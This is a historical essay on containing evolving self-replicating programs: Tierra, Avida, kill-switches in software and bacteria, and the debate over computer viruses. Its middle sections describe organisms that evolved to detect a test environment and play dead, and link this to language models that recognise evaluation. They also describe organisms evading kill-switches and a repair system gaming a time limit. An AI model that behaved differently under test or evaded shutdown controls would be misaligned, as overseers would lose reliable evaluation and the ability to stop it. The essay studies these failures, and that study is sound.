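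The brittleness claim is weaker than it looks, because even if almost no possible machine-code programs work, it does not follow that machine code cannot evolve. There are 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible Tierran programs of 80 instructions. The share that can copy themselves may well be close to zero too, yet Tierran organisms evolve readily. Selection only has to work on small changes to a program that already copies itself, and the ancestor has just 400 variants that differ from it by a single bit (80 instructions of five bits each). If even a few of those copy themselves as well as the ancestor does, evolution can start. To show that real machine code cannot evolve, somebody would have to measure how often small changes to working programs leave them working. Ray made a similar argument to the sceptics at Los Alamos, replying that life evolved even though mutations in living things are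 also almost always harmful or useless.

Ray designed Tierran so that more mutations would be harmless. Core War's language has ten basic instructions, but he calculated that it has about 100 billion if every combination of instruction, numbers and addressing modes is counted separately. Tierran has only 32, so a random change to an instruction always yields a valid one. Tierran programs also jump by searching for a pattern instead of going to a numerical address. If a mutation inserts an instruction, the search still finds the pattern, whereas every jump to a fixed address beyond that point would land one place short.

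Brittleness may therefore protect real computers only until someone designs less brittle machine code. In *Artificial Life*, Farmer and Belin (1990) encouraged such work. They called the search for more robust self-reproducing patterns probably the central problem of the field, and hoped for ordinary software that could adapt and add to itself. They also expected that someone would eventually create a computer virus with a robust capacity to evolve, whereas Ray thought viruses were unlikely ever to evolve. He and Farmer agreed that the machine code of 1990 was brittle, but disagreed about how long it would remain so.

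### VENUS and the claim of a norm

When Ray visited Los Alamos, Rasmussen already had a system of the kind that Langton and Farmer recommended. His system, VENUS, was an evolving version of Core War, which Adami describes as a "reserve" for computer viruses. Each location in its simulated memory held resources that were replenished at a steady rate, and a program could run only where there were enough of them. Farmer and Belin report that when resources were plentiful, simple self-copying programs emerged from partly random starting conditions. According to Adami, copying programs overwrote their neighbours and populations soon died out, a problem that Tierra solved with write protection.

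Farmer and Belin wrote that the programs in VENUS could not escape into the computer's operating system. They added that such a protocol "is followed by all responsible researchers in artificial life".

Farmer and Belin give no evidence or citation for this, and they mention no written rule, committee or penalty. The word "responsible" also makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone who worked without containment would not count as responsible.

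Still, the claim may have been true when Farmer and Belin made it. They say very few researchers were actively studying artificial life, and they thank five of them, including Langton and Rasmussen, for comments on the paper. In a field that small, Farmer could have known from conversation how most of his colleagues worked. The practice was a habit among people who knew one another, and may not have amounted to a norm.

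Ray's case shows how such a habit spreads and how easily it might not have reached him. He came from outside the field with a plan that broke the norm, and changed it after people he respected gave him a better idea. Before he began Tierra, he had written a self-replicating program for a real computer, apparently without asking anyone, though that program did not mutate. If he had not contacted Langton, nothing would have stopped him from going further. He could work at home on a laptop, so he did not need permission from administrators, as Cohen had when he experimented on their machines. The Internet Activities Board had addressed experiments on the Internet, not on private computers.

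Ray also had reasons to comply that were unrelated to safety. The virtual computer made his programs portable and, most important to him, let them evolve. Researchers who adopt a precaution because it improves their experiments deserve some credit, but we can infer little from their example about what they would do if the precaution hindered their work.

*Viruses Are Good for You*, published in *Wired* in 1995, is weak evidence that the habit did not last. It describes three groups of "heretics" who were creating computer viruses, one of which was scientists. But it uses "viruses" for any self-replicating program, including digital organisms, so some of these scientists may have been working inside virtual machines, as Farmer and Belin recommended. The word "heretics" at least suggests that other people disapproved.

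### Ray's recommendations of 1994

Ray was more cautious about the future than about Tierra. In *Living Together*, Ray (1994) argued that people should regard any freely evolving artificial entity as potentially dangerous to organic life, and confine it at least until they understand what it can do. He repeated that evolving programs probably could not live on normal computers, but conceded that this "remains untested".

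Ray's first recommendation was to restrict the peripherals of autonomous evolving programs, even those that run on a virtual machine. He reasoned that evolution favours whatever helps an organism reproduce, so a confined organism's interests may conflict with people's. His example was the film *Terminator 2*, in which a military computer system defends itself with the nuclear weapons it controls when people try to switch it off. A program with access to such weapons could do harm without escaping. For people who wanted evolving organisms for company or for their beauty, he suggested the digital equivalent of an aquarium, with no dangerous peripherals attached.

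He also expected people to breed digital organisms for useful work, much as farmers breed cattle and rice. He advised breeders to "neuter" the finished programs so that they could not replicate, and to run them where nothing caused mutations. This is good advice because each precaution would limit the damage if the other failed. A sterile program that mutated could not pass the mutation on, and a program that could still replicate would not adapt without mutations.

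Stopping programs from reproducing and stopping them from evolving are both harder than they sound. Parasites in Ray's Tierra have no working copying code but reproduce by running a neighbour's, so removing a program's copying code sterilises it only if no neighbour has copying code it can run. When Ray switched off mutation, the organisms kept evolving because sloppy copying by parasites mixed pieces of different genomes. Even a sterile program can do harm if it has dangerous peripherals.

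Ray recommended special containment facilities for self-replicating machines and synthetic organisms, with the containment designed case by case. He urged researchers to move their work into these facilities as soon as any such technology came close to replicating itself. In 1994 the only artificial self-replicators outside computers were some simple organic molecules. Chemists were trying to make RNA that could copy itself, while self-replicating robots and nanotechnology had only been discussed. Ray saw more potential for conflict with these technologies because they would share people's physical space and perhaps compete with them for materials. He therefore returned to physical isolation, which he had given up for software in 1989. He had little choice, since a robot or a molecule does not need an interpreter to run and so would not become inert outside the laboratory.

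### What the safety argument assumes

Ray sometimes described Tierra's containment in absolute terms. He wrote in one paper's abstract that the organisms "can not escape", and *The Virtual Machine* promises "absolute security". These claims hold only if the interpreter works correctly, the organisms have no dangerous peripherals, and no other machine can run their code.

Besides limiting organisms to a short list of instructions, a correct interpreter has to check the addresses they use. Tierran organisms cannot write a numerical address into an instruction, but they can build up numbers in their registers by flipping and shifting bits. If an organism in a soup with addresses from 0 to 59,999 tries to write to address 60,005, the interpreter must block the write. Ray wrote Tierra in C, which does not check such limits automatically, so if he had omitted the check, the instruction could have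 changed the interpreter's own memory.

An evolving population is also an unusually thorough test of an interpreter. At Ray's usual setting of one random bit flip per 10,000 instructions executed, his laptop produced about 1,200 flips an hour, in addition to copying errors. Most interpreter faults exposed this way would only crash the simulation. But if exploiting a fault helped an organism make more copies, selection would favor that organism, whether or not the fault also let it reach beyond the soup.

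The assumption about peripherals depends on everything that connects Tierra to its users, not just on the instruction set. The genebank manager wrote the organisms' code to disk, so the organisms did affect the host, although they could not choose the file's name or location and nothing executed its contents. Any later feature could widen such a channel. According to the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, Ray proposed in the summer of 1994 that Tierra be released on the Internet, which would make a network part of the organisms' world.

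The *Containment* section of Ray's proposal for the network version of Tierra compares running a Tierran organism on a real computer with running a Macintosh program on an IBM PC. The comparison is apt but less reassuring than he intended. *The Virtual Machine* mentions software that lets a Macintosh run IBM programs, which shows that people can overcome this kind of incompatibility if they want to.

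Tierra's organisms can run only on its virtual computer. Copying Tierra to another machine is safe because the copy includes both the soup that holds the organisms and the interpreter that runs them. The danger is that someone could translate an organism into real machine code, which would let it copy itself in real memory without an interpreter. Ray made the ancestor by translating his earlier self-replicating program from the code of a real computer into Tierran, and a programmer could do the reverse. An organism could not translate itself, and a person would not translate one through carelessness, so the virtual computer still protects against the accidents that would have defeated physical barriers such as metal bars. It offers much less protection against sabotage, although a translated organism would at least stop evolving if real machine code is as easily broken by mutation as Ray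 believed.

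## 1990–2019: how simulated organisms are killed, and how they evolved around it

Tierra's virtual computer kept the organisms away from the host machine, but it didn't limit their numbers. A program whose only task is to copy itself never finishes, so it doesn't halt as an ordinary program does, and it doesn't wear out, because computers make so few mistakes. Ray (1995), in *Artificial Death*, concluded that designers of artificial-life systems generally have to add death themselves, and that each had found a different way to do it.

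### Tierra's reaper

Ray's ancestor and its descendants needed about 400,000 instructions to fill most of the soup, which took about two minutes on his laptop. Without deaths, there would then have been no room for further births, and evolution would have stopped. Tierra's operating system therefore included a routine that Ray called the reaper. (It has nothing to do with the 1971 program Reaper, which hunted Creeper.) Ray (1995), in *Mortality*, gives its rules:

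1. A newborn organism joins the bottom of a queue.
2. An organism that causes an error moves up one place, unless the organism ahead of it has made more errors.
3. Two instructions are hard to execute without an error. An organism that succeeds at one of them moves down one place, unless it has made more errors than the organism below it.
4. When memory fills to a set level, for example 80 per cent, the reaper starts killing the organism at the top of the queue to make room.

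Suppose A is at the top of the queue with no errors, B is next with two, and C is at the bottom with none. B makes a third error and passes A. C makes its first error and passes A too, but it can't pass B until it has made as many errors. After two more, it moves to the top. If memory fills up now, C dies first, although it is the youngest, and A, the oldest, is last in line.

A single success or error had little effect on when an organism died. The full soup held about 375 organisms of the ancestor's length, so if each of them reproduced once, roughly 375 organisms had to die, and moving down the queue a place or two delayed death only briefly. But a broken program that caused one error after another could soon climb the whole queue. The reaper therefore removed badly flawed organisms quickly and killed the others roughly in order of age. Ray found that organisms in a newly filled soup generally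 reproduced only once before they died.

Under these conditions, an organism did best by reproducing before it reached the top, and faster than its competitors. If every organism gets the same amount of processor time, a shorter one finishes its copy sooner. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that evolution made the programs more efficient by a factor of 5.75. With that improvement, a first copy that took the ancestor 839 instructions would take about 146.

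The reaper kept memory about 80 per cent full for the rest of a run. It limited the memory in use, not the number of organisms, so if every organism shrank to half its length, twice as many would fit under the same limit.

Tierra's reaper killed an organism by taking away its memory and processor time, but left its code in the soup until another organism wrote over it. Ray suspected that parasites could not tell living code from dead code, and that this was one reason pieces of different genomes became mixed.

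### Parasites and resistant hosts

The best-known products of this competition were parasites only 45 instructions long, which a single flipped bit could create. The ancestor marks the start of its copying code with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If a mutation changes the 1100 to 1110, the organism finds an end marker in the middle of its code and calculates its length as 45 instead of 80. It then reserves space for 45 instructions for its offspring and copies only the first 45, which do not include the copying code.

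The offspring cannot reproduce alone, but when it calls for its copying code, the interpreter searches the nearby soup, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and may find the matching pattern in a complete organism. The offspring then acts as a parasite, running its neighbour's code to copy itself. These parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which would take about a quarter of an hour on Ray's laptop.

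A parasite harmed its host by competing with it, not by damaging its code or taking its processor time. When the soup was full, this competition was deadly, because every parasite born brought another organism's death closer. Parasites could multiply faster than the ancestor because they had only 45 instructions to copy, 44 per cent fewer. When they became too common, they ran short of hosts and their numbers fell. Ray found that the parasite and the ancestor could coexist indefinitely in a repeating cycle.

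Hosts then evolved resistance to the parasites. Ray placed one parasite between two organisms of a particular 79-instruction type. It reproduced a little at first, but its descendants soon disappeared. According to Levy, the resistant hosts no longer kept a record of their own size and position after reproducing. A parasite that relied on a host's code for this record lost the information about itself too, and could not reproduce again. The host had to measure itself again before each copy, which took extra code and processor time, but it gained more from eliminating the parasites.

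Some later parasites, 51 instructions long, could survive alongside the resistant hosts. Levy writes that these parasites could measure themselves and so recover the information that the host's code had made them lose. Ray tested 14 other parasite genotypes of the same length against the resistant host, and none survived.

Other hosts, called "hyper-parasites", went further and exploited the parasites. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite spent its processor time copying the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites extinct.

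Ray had not planned any of this, and none of the reaper's rules concerned parasites. He had only ensured that each birth would require a death. That favoured any change that let an organism reproduce at its neighbours' expense, including changes that would have been useless in an empty soup.

### Other ways to kill a program

In *Artificial Death*, Ray lists some of the versions of Tierra and similar systems in which death worked differently. Barton-Davis removed the reaper's queue. Instead, an organism's instructions went wrong more often as it aged, and it died when the error rate reached 100 per cent. Litherland made organisms die from local crowding, and Davidge killed those whose processors held certain values.

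Gray allowed each organism six attempts at reproduction and then killed it. Like the timers on the Xerox worm's segments, this doesn't limit the population. If an average organism succeeds in two of its six attempts, the population still doubles every generation.

Skipper's method shows how a built-in kill-switch can work as designed and still go wrong. He added a "suicide" instruction that ended any program that executed it. But organisms in such systems can run one another's code, as the parasites did. Ray explains that selection therefore favored organisms that carried the suicide instruction without executing it and killed others by getting them to execute it.

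### Death in Avida

Adami began working with Tierra in 1992 and found it limiting as a tool for experiments. In the summer of 1993, he started building Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. Avida has no reaper. Ofria and Wilke's *Avida* describes a world with a fixed number of cells, each able to hold one organism. When an organism reproduces, the software places the offspring in a cell and kills any organism already there, whether or not that organism has reproduced.

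The experimenter decides where offspring can go. On a grid, each cell has eight neighbours, while in a well-mixed world every cell is a neighbour of every other. The software usually either puts the offspring in a random cell in the neighbourhood, or fills empty cells first and then replaces the oldest organism there.

With random replacement, about half of all organisms die before producing any offspring. This is roughly what we should expect, because each birth in a full world causes one death, so an average organism is as likely to be replaced in a given period as to reproduce. If both events come at random times, either is equally likely to come first. Replacing the oldest organism gives most organisms a chance to reproduce, and experiments have shown that this makes evolution faster. On a grid, the organism that dies is the parent itself 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 11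 per cent if the software chose at random among the parent and its eight neighbours.

Avida also offers an age limit, which kills an organism after it has executed a certain number of instructions. The experimenter can fix this number or make it proportional to genome length. The limit is off by default, so in a standard Avida experiment an organism dies only when a newborn replaces it. The weakness of a proportional limit is that an organism whose genome grows is also allowed to live longer. Whether that would help it reproduce depends on how much longer the larger genome takes to copy.

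Ofria and Wilke warn that if organisms die only when newborns replace them, a population can lose all ability to reproduce and yet persist, because nothing removes the sterile programs. Anyone who watched only the number of occupied cells would see a full and apparently healthy world. The opposite happened at Xerox, where the worm could not detect crashed segments and kept replacing them.

### Ofria's test environment

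Both the reaper and Avida's replacement rules keep a population within its limits without targeting a particular trait. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ofria tried to be more selective by killing every mutant that reproduced faster than its parent.

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. An organism in such an environment can benefit from robustness, which means that mutations harm it less. It can also reproduce faster by performing the logical tasks that Avida rewards with processor time. Ofria wanted to study robustness alone, so he had to prevent the organisms from evolving to reproduce faster.

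He programmed Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred. The software put the mutant in a separate test environment and measured how fast it reproduced there. It eliminated any mutant that reproduced faster than its parent and left the others in the population. This should have kept reproduction rates from rising, and at first they remained constant, but later they began to rise again.

The cause turned out to be the numbers that organisms receive as input for their tasks. These numbers varied in the normal environment but stayed the same in Ofria's test environment. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's numbers and stop reproducing when they received them, which Lehman and colleagues liken to playing dead in front of a predator. Back in the population, they reproduced faster than their parents.

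No organism had to understand that it was being tested for this to happen. If a mutation happens to make an organism stop reproducing when it receives the input number used in the test, its measured rate is zero and it passes. Its descendants can then acquire mutations that make them reproduce faster outside the test, and still pass. Mutants without this response that become equally fast fail the test and die, so the test itself gave the evasive organisms their advantage.

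Ofria's rule was also easy to evade because it removed only mutants that reproduced too fast. An organism that seemed unable to reproduce passed. He could have rejected those organisms too, but that would have removed many truly harmful mutations, which he needed to study robustness.

His first fix was to give the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, because the organisms could no longer recognise the test, but reproduction rates still rose. The organisms now used the random inputs to perform their tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test, and if it survived, it could gain from the task later.

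More testing would have helped, though probably only to a limited extent. An organism that performs a task half the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of not performing it in any of five independent tests, but one that performs it a tenth of the time has a 59 per cent chance. More tests would therefore have favoured organisms that performed the task less often, which would have reduced their advantage but not necessarily eliminated it.

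Ofria solved the problem when he stopped relying on the separate environment. He instead tracked how fast organisms reproduced along each line of descent in the actual population, and eliminated any running organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. Organisms could no longer avoid elimination by behaving differently in a test.

The evidence is a single first-hand account, one of 32 that Lehman and colleagues chose from about 90 submissions. They were looking for surprising stories, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such evasion happens. The account also omits population sizes and the number of generations the evasion took. It does show that simple evolving programs can defeat a test that an expert designed, and defeat it again after he repairs it. Developers of language models now have a related problem with models that recognise when they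 are being tested.

Another case in the same collection involves GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Its users had set a limit on processor time to stop programs that would otherwise run forever. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. Because a sleeping program does no computation, these programs never reached the limit, but they never finished either. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them. Like Ofria's organisms, they survived because the rule measured something slightly different from what its designers cared about.

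### When self-destruction pays

Many single-celled organisms carry genes for killing themselves, even though natural selection has so far seemed to work against any mechanism that kills organisms. Biologists call this self-killing programmed cell death. It is easy to explain in an animal, because the death of some cells can help the whole body. *Programmed cell death can increase the efficacy of microbial bet hedging* calls it a conundrum in single-celled organisms, where the cell that dies is the whole organism.

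The main explanation is kin selection. A gene that harms its carrier can still spread if it gives enough help to relatives that carry the same gene. Suppose a gene makes one carrier in ten kill itself before reproducing. The nine survivors must then each leave about 11 per cent more offspring to make up for the loss (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). For the gene to spread, the benefit of each death must also go mainly to other carriers. If it were spread evenly over the whole population, the gene would become rarer however large the benefit was, because organisms without the gene would gain just as much and none of them would kill themselves.

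Goings, Clune and colleagues (2004), in *Kin Selection: The Rise and Fall of Kin-Cheaters*, tested this in Avida. They based the design on bacteria that burst and release a toxin that kills unrelated bacteria nearby. An Avida organism could kill unrelated organisms within a certain radius, but only by killing itself. Self-sacrifice evolved, and it was more common in worlds where offspring stayed near their parents than in well-mixed worlds, where any organism could be a neighbour.

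It was less clear whether kin selection could produce self-destruction or only preserve it once it existed. An environmental change might have first triggered self-destruction, for example, or the gene for it might have spread because it happened to sit beside a very useful mutation. These possibilities are hard to separate in bacteria because an experimenter would have to control whether relatives benefit from a death, which can be set directly in Avida.

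Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, used an artificial-life model and found that kin selection alone was sufficient for self-destruction to evolve. Self-destruction was more beneficial when the dying organism gave resources to nearby relatives than when it injured unrelated organisms. One plausible reason is that injuring a competitor leaves space and resources that anyone can take, including other competitors. The model shows that self-destruction can evolve this way, but not that it did so in nature. *The concepts and origins of cell mortality* argues that kin or group selection may preserve programmed cell death in one lineage, while in another it is only a side effect of starvation or other stress.

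A limited lifespan can also evolve. In the models of *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (2015), shorter-lived organisms do better than longer-lived ones, but only after many generations and only if the population is spread out in space and can exhaust its resources locally. Roughly, organisms that live too long use up what their descendants need. Many variations of the model give the same result.

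It would be difficult for a designer to use this to make a built-in kill-switch last. Selection preserves self-destruction when a few deaths help the surviving relatives. An operator who wants to end a population needs every copy to die, which leaves no relatives to benefit. Selection might keep the machinery for self-destruction working while the response to the operator's signal decays, because nothing in the organisms' ordinary lives depends on that response.

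### Kill-switches in bacteria

Biologists who engineer bacteria face this problem in practice. They want some modified microbes to work outside the laboratory, for instance in a patient's gut, and to die if they leave their intended location.

Chan, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *"Deadman" and "Passcode" Microbial Kill Switches for Bacterial Containment*, built two such switches into the bacterium *E. coli*. The Deadman switch kills a bacterium that stops receiving a particular chemical. The Passcode switch kills it unless a certain combination of chemical conditions is present. Both work in the opposite way to the Xerox stop packet, which had to reach a segment to stop it. They kill when the required conditions are missing, so a bacterium that escapes with a working Deadman switch dies without anyone having to send it a signal.

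This protects against a lost signal but not against a broken switch, because a bacterium survives with or without the chemical if a mutation disables its toxin gene. Researchers commonly judge such systems by the United States National Institutes of Health benchmark that fewer than one cell in 100 million should escape.

One in a hundred million sounds very safe, but bacteria are numerous. Let u be the chance that a copy loses its switch and N the number of copies. The chance that one copy keeps the switch is 1 − u, so if losses are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − u)ᴺ. For small u, this is close to e^(−Nu). The chance of at least one escape is therefore

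1 − e^(−Nu).

If u is one in 10⁸, the chance of an escape is 1 per cent with a million copies and 63 per cent with a hundred million. With a billion, roughly the number of bacteria in a millilitre of dense culture, an escape is almost certain, and about ten are expected. To keep the chance at 1 per cent with a billion copies, u would have to be about one in 10¹¹.

The longer the bacteria grow before anyone triggers the switch, the more broken switches accumulate. If one bacterium in 10⁸ loses its switch in each generation and the loss doesn't affect growth, about 1.4 bacteria in a million have a broken switch after 140 generations. But a kill-switch usually slows growth, for example because a little toxin leaks out even when the switch is off. If bacteria without a working switch grow 10 per cent more per generation, they make up about 6 per cent of the population after 140 generations, instead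 of 1.4 in a million.

Later studies have therefore concentrated on stability. In *Rational Design of Evolutionarily Stable Microbial Kill Switches*, Stirling and colleagues (2017) adjusted the balance between toxin and antitoxin to find designs that bacteria would keep. Their two switches still worked after at least 140 generations in the laboratory. One of them kills bacteria in the cold, so that they die after leaving a warm body. After ten days in the mammalian gut, fewer than one bacterium in 10⁵ escaped the switch. That is impressive for a switch under such pressure, but it is a thousand times weaker than a guarantee of one in 10⁸.

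Adding a second switch helps because, if each fails independently in one bacterium in 10⁵, both fail in only one in 10¹⁰. But a bacterium with one broken switch survives as long as nobody triggers the other, and its descendants then need only one more mutation to escape. A single mutation may also disable both switches if they share a part.

### Deleting a switch and evading one

The same formula applies to digital organisms, which usually copy themselves much less accurately. In Tierra, Ray generally set the copying error rate at one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. If he had given the ancestor a five-instruction kill-switch that any change would break, between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent of copies would have lost it. If each of the 375 organisms in a full soup made one copy, the chance of at least one escape would be between 53 and 85 per cent. Unlike a kill-switch in a worm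 that copied itself exactly, this one would hardly outlast the first few generations.

Tierra's reaper and Ofria's test were outside the organisms' code, so organisms could evade them only by changing their behaviour. How much this helped depended on what each one measured. The reaper responded to errors and age, so organisms could delay death a little by making fewer errors. They could avoid death altogether under Ofria's first test by acting differently in the one environment where it measured them. His final method was much harder to evade because it measured reproduction where it took place.

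Organisms can't evolve around an external switch that doesn't respond to them. If Ray had closed Tierra, the interpreter would have stopped running every organism at once, including the resistant hosts and the hyper-parasites, regardless of what traits they had evolved. The switch works only if the operator can reach every machine running the organisms and knows there is a reason to stop them. In his experiment, Ofria learned there was a problem because reproduction rates were rising while the test he had built to detect faster mutants was still passing those mutants.

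## 1990–2021: what computer viruses taught about control and recall

Ray could stop every organism in Tierra by closing one program on his laptop, but nobody can stop a computer virus that way, because its copies run on other people's machines. Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, wrote that experience had shown that viruses "cannot be recalled or controlled". He made the claim near the end of a paper about whether a computer virus is a form of life.

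### Are viruses alive?

Farmer and Belin had come close to saying yes in 1990. They listed eight properties that they associated with life and checked computer viruses against each. Spafford used the same list, with growth as a ninth. (Farmer and Belin had considered growth, but crystals and garbage dumps grow too.)

| Property | Farmer and Belin | Spafford |
|---|---|---|
| Is a pattern, not a particular object | Yes | Nearly, though it is doubtful that the pattern exists in space |
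| Reproduces itself | Yes | Apparently, but the computer does the copying |
| Stores a description of itself | Yes | Yes, the clearest match |
| Has a metabolism | Yes, by using the computer's energy | No |
| Interacts with its environment | Yes | Yes |
| Has parts that depend on one another | Yes | Yes, but it works again after someone takes it apart and reassembles it |
| Is stable when disturbed | Partly | Yes |
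| Can evolve | Mainly through human programmers | No |
| Grows | Not on their list | Yes, with infected systems roughly doubling each year |

Spafford argued that a computer virus reproduces only in the sense that a photocopier's blueprints do if somebody builds the machine and uses it to copy them. He made a similar objection about metabolism, that the computer would use the same energy running a game. That was fair in 1994, though modern processors save power when they have little to do. But both objections would also count against biological viruses, which rely on their hosts' metabolism, as Farmer and Belin pointed out, and against Tierra's organisms, which rely on the interpreter.

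Farmer and Belin judged the stability of viruses by their resistance to electrical disturbances, and thought that viruses withstood small ones but that many did not withstand large ones. Spafford considered changes in a virus's surroundings instead, and noted that some viruses ran on most kinds of popular personal computer with almost any software, which few commercial programs could match. In discussing evolution, Farmer and Belin noted that random changes to a virus's own code almost always broke it. Viruses can therefore be very hard to get rid of even if they are too fragile to evolve.

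They largely agreed about evolution. Some IBM PC viruses had more than a dozen known variants, but programmers had apparently written them, either to get past antivirus software or to do different damage. Spafford mentions one case that looks a little like breeding, in which two strains of a Macintosh virus combined into infections unlike either parent, though the offspring usually could not spread. Polymorphic viruses changed their code with every copy, so a scanner looking for a fixed sequence would miss them. A programmer had designed how the code varied, and the changes did not affect what the virus did.

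Spafford thought that a virus capable of real evolution would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the programs it infected, and might find too few computers able to run it. He was probably wrong about the size, since Tierra's ancestor had only 80 instructions, though in a language that Ray had designed for evolution. Mark Ludwig, a physicist in Arizona, had come closer to an evolving virus on real computers. According to *Viruses Are Good for You*, he published a tool in late 1993 that let an ordinary PC virus vary its disguise and pass on any disguise that had escaped the scanners. In his experiments these viruses easily evaded the scanners of the time. This is heritable variation under selection, although only the disguise could evolve.

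Farmer and Belin treated life as a matter of degree and ranked computer viruses somewhat below biological ones. Spafford concluded that computer viruses were not alive and could not be unless the definition of life changed drastically. For containment, whether a program is alive matters less than where its variants come from. Programmers produce variants much more slowly than random mutation does. White and colleagues counted three or four new PC viruses a day in 1995, whereas Ray's laptop had produced about 1,200 random bit flips an hour. But most random changes are useless, while a programmer can study a defence and change twenty instructions at once to get past it.

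### Spafford's rules for research

Spafford compared experiments with computer viruses to experiments with smallpox or anthrax, which might yield knowledge but could end in disaster. Viruses run without the computer owner's knowledge or consent. Even viruses meant to be harmless do damage, because they have bugs and interfere with other software in unexpected ways. He also thought that releasing a virus as an experiment was poor science, since it lacked controls, a strong hypothesis and the consent of its subjects.

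He wanted the research to continue, but with fail-safe methods, under which a mistake would do no harm, and he considered finding them a major research topic. He suggested using a computing environment so different from every existing computer that a virus would not work outside it. His example was Core War, and Ray's virtual computer follows the same idea. He also suggested studying only existing viruses, in environments that researchers already knew. Either rule would have excluded the experiment Ray first planned in 1989, which was to run new mutating programs in the machine code of a real computer.

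Spafford also objected to contests for the shortest or most useful virus. He feared they would attract careless people to self-reproducing code, which he called "easier to write than to control".

The smallpox comparison suits viruses written for real computers better than programs written for a custom environment. A Core War program is harmless outside its simulator, whereas smallpox would endanger people outside the laboratory no matter what room it was kept in. But an invented computer can't run the viruses that infect real ones, so anyone who wants to learn how to remove those viruses has to give them a system they can infect.

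### IBM's virus laboratory

IBM did this at its Watson Research Center in Hawthorne, New York. *The Internet Strikes Back*, Kleiner's May 1997 article in *New Scientist*, describes a small, windowless room lined with PCs, with hundreds of infected floppy disks in piles and half-open drawers. The room held most of the roughly 12,000 known viruses. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White were building what they called an immune system for computer networks, which would analyse new viruses and distribute the cures automatically.

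Kephart demonstrated it by infecting a PC with a virus its scanner could not recognise. The antivirus software compared the PC's programs with earlier records, found that one had changed, and tried to repair it. But to catch the virus elsewhere, the scanner needed a signature, a short piece of code that always appears in the virus and never in legitimate programs. An infected PC would therefore encrypt the suspect file and send it to a central analyser, which in the demonstration was a couple of feet away.

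The analyser ran the infected file in a virtual machine that, unlike Ray's, imitated an ordinary computer. The machine contained decoy programs, which the analyser ran, read, altered and copied to get the virus to infect them. The analyser then compared the decoys before and after to work out how the virus attached itself and how to remove it. Next, it searched the virus for a sequence that did not occur in any of tens of thousands of legitimate programs, and sent this signature back with repair instructions. The demonstration took about a minute. In IBM's own tests, the software chose better signatures than human experts.

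Ray's virtual computer was safe because its organisms could not work anywhere else. IBM's virtual computer had to behave like a normal PC, or the viruses would not have infected the decoys. Any virus that escaped would therefore have worked on other PCs, so IBM depended entirely on barriers, namely the virtual machine and whatever separated the room's disks and computers from others. The laboratory followed Spafford's advice to study existing viruses, but its job was to run the ones that nobody had yet examined.

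IBM accepted this because viruses had begun to spread faster than antivirus updates. Antivirus companies sent out new signatures every few months, which had been good enough while viruses travelled on floppy disks and took years to spread worldwide. By 1997, viruses hidden in word-processing documents were spreading worldwide by email in weeks. Kephart and White wanted the cure to spread faster than the virus. In terms of the threshold White and colleagues had described, they were trying to raise the virus's death rate before its birth rate grew too high to match.

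Jimmy Kuo, a researcher at the rival company McAfee, thought such a system should never run without a person checking its results. He had a point, because if the analyser chose a signature that also occurred in a legitimate program, the mistake would spread as fast as a cure, and antivirus software everywhere might attack that program.

### The case for useful viruses

A virus could perhaps carry repairs that had to spread as fast as viruses do. Fred Cohen was the best-known advocate of useful viruses. His experiments in 1983 had shown how quickly a virus could take over a shared computer. He had also shown that a virus could in principle carry out any computation, and he had practical uses in mind.

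Cohen's main example was a set of small maintenance programs, which he later called "live programs". They copied themselves around a network and did chores such as deleting temporary files. Bontchev's *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* explains how Cohen meant to control them. Users invited the programs by creating a file with a particular name, and no program would settle on a machine without one. Each program also recorded how much work it had done, and a built-in mechanism killed those that had done too little. *Viruses Are Good for You* describes an experiment in which the programs randomly varied how they searched for unwanted files, and the strategies that wasted the fewest resources survived.

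Tying a program's lifespan to its work has an advantage over a simple timer. The Xerox worm kept running even as timers ended its segments, whereas programs that die for lack of work should become fewer as the work runs out. But both of Cohen's controls are built-in switches that depend on each copy looking for the invitation and keeping an accurate record. If mutation could alter the record-keeping code, selection would favour programs that overstated their work, because that is much easier than doing more of it.

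*Liveware* (Witten, Thimbleby and colleagues, 1991) made a more modest proposal for people who cooperate informally and whose personal computers have no proper network. An earlier version, *New Approach to Sharing Data in Social Networks* (1990), explains that information would pass between their computers as an unobtrusive side-effect of ordinary contact. A system of ownership would prevent conflicting updates.

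Spafford described Liveware as a modified form of virus that announces its presence and asks the user for permission. He wrote that most people in the field considered "good virus" a contradiction in terms, but he acknowledged that modified viruses of this kind might prove valuable. He knew of no one outside Thimbleby's group who had developed any.

### Bontchev's objections and conditions

Vesselin Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus. In 1994 he sorted their answers into twelve objections and tested several proposals against them.

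Half of the objections were technical. A virus writer can't control where the virus spreads, so it may reach machines on which nobody has tested it, including models that didn't exist when it was written. If the writer later finds a bug, replacing every copy is almost impossible. Antivirus software can't reliably tell a good virus from a bad one, and false alarms waste as much of users' time as real infections. The copies also take up memory and processor time. A virus that alters other programs will disable those that check themselves for changes. Asking for permission first can be worse, and Bontchev imagines a hospital computer that waits for an answer while a patient dies. Finally, his respondents argued, an ordinary program could do anything a useful virus could, without the risks of replication.

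The legal and ethical objections were about other people's property. Many countries prohibit altering someone's data without permission, whatever the purpose. The owner of a program may also lose the right to technical support if the program is changed. Bontchev knew of a lawyer with poor sight who relied on special software to enlarge his documents. When a fairly harmless virus infected the lawyer's machine, the software's producer refused to help him until he had removed the virus and reinstalled everything. Bontchev's respondents also worried that attackers would hide damaging code in a trusted virus, and that virus writers would use the idea as an excuse. Many virus writers were already quoting Cohen, often without having understood him.

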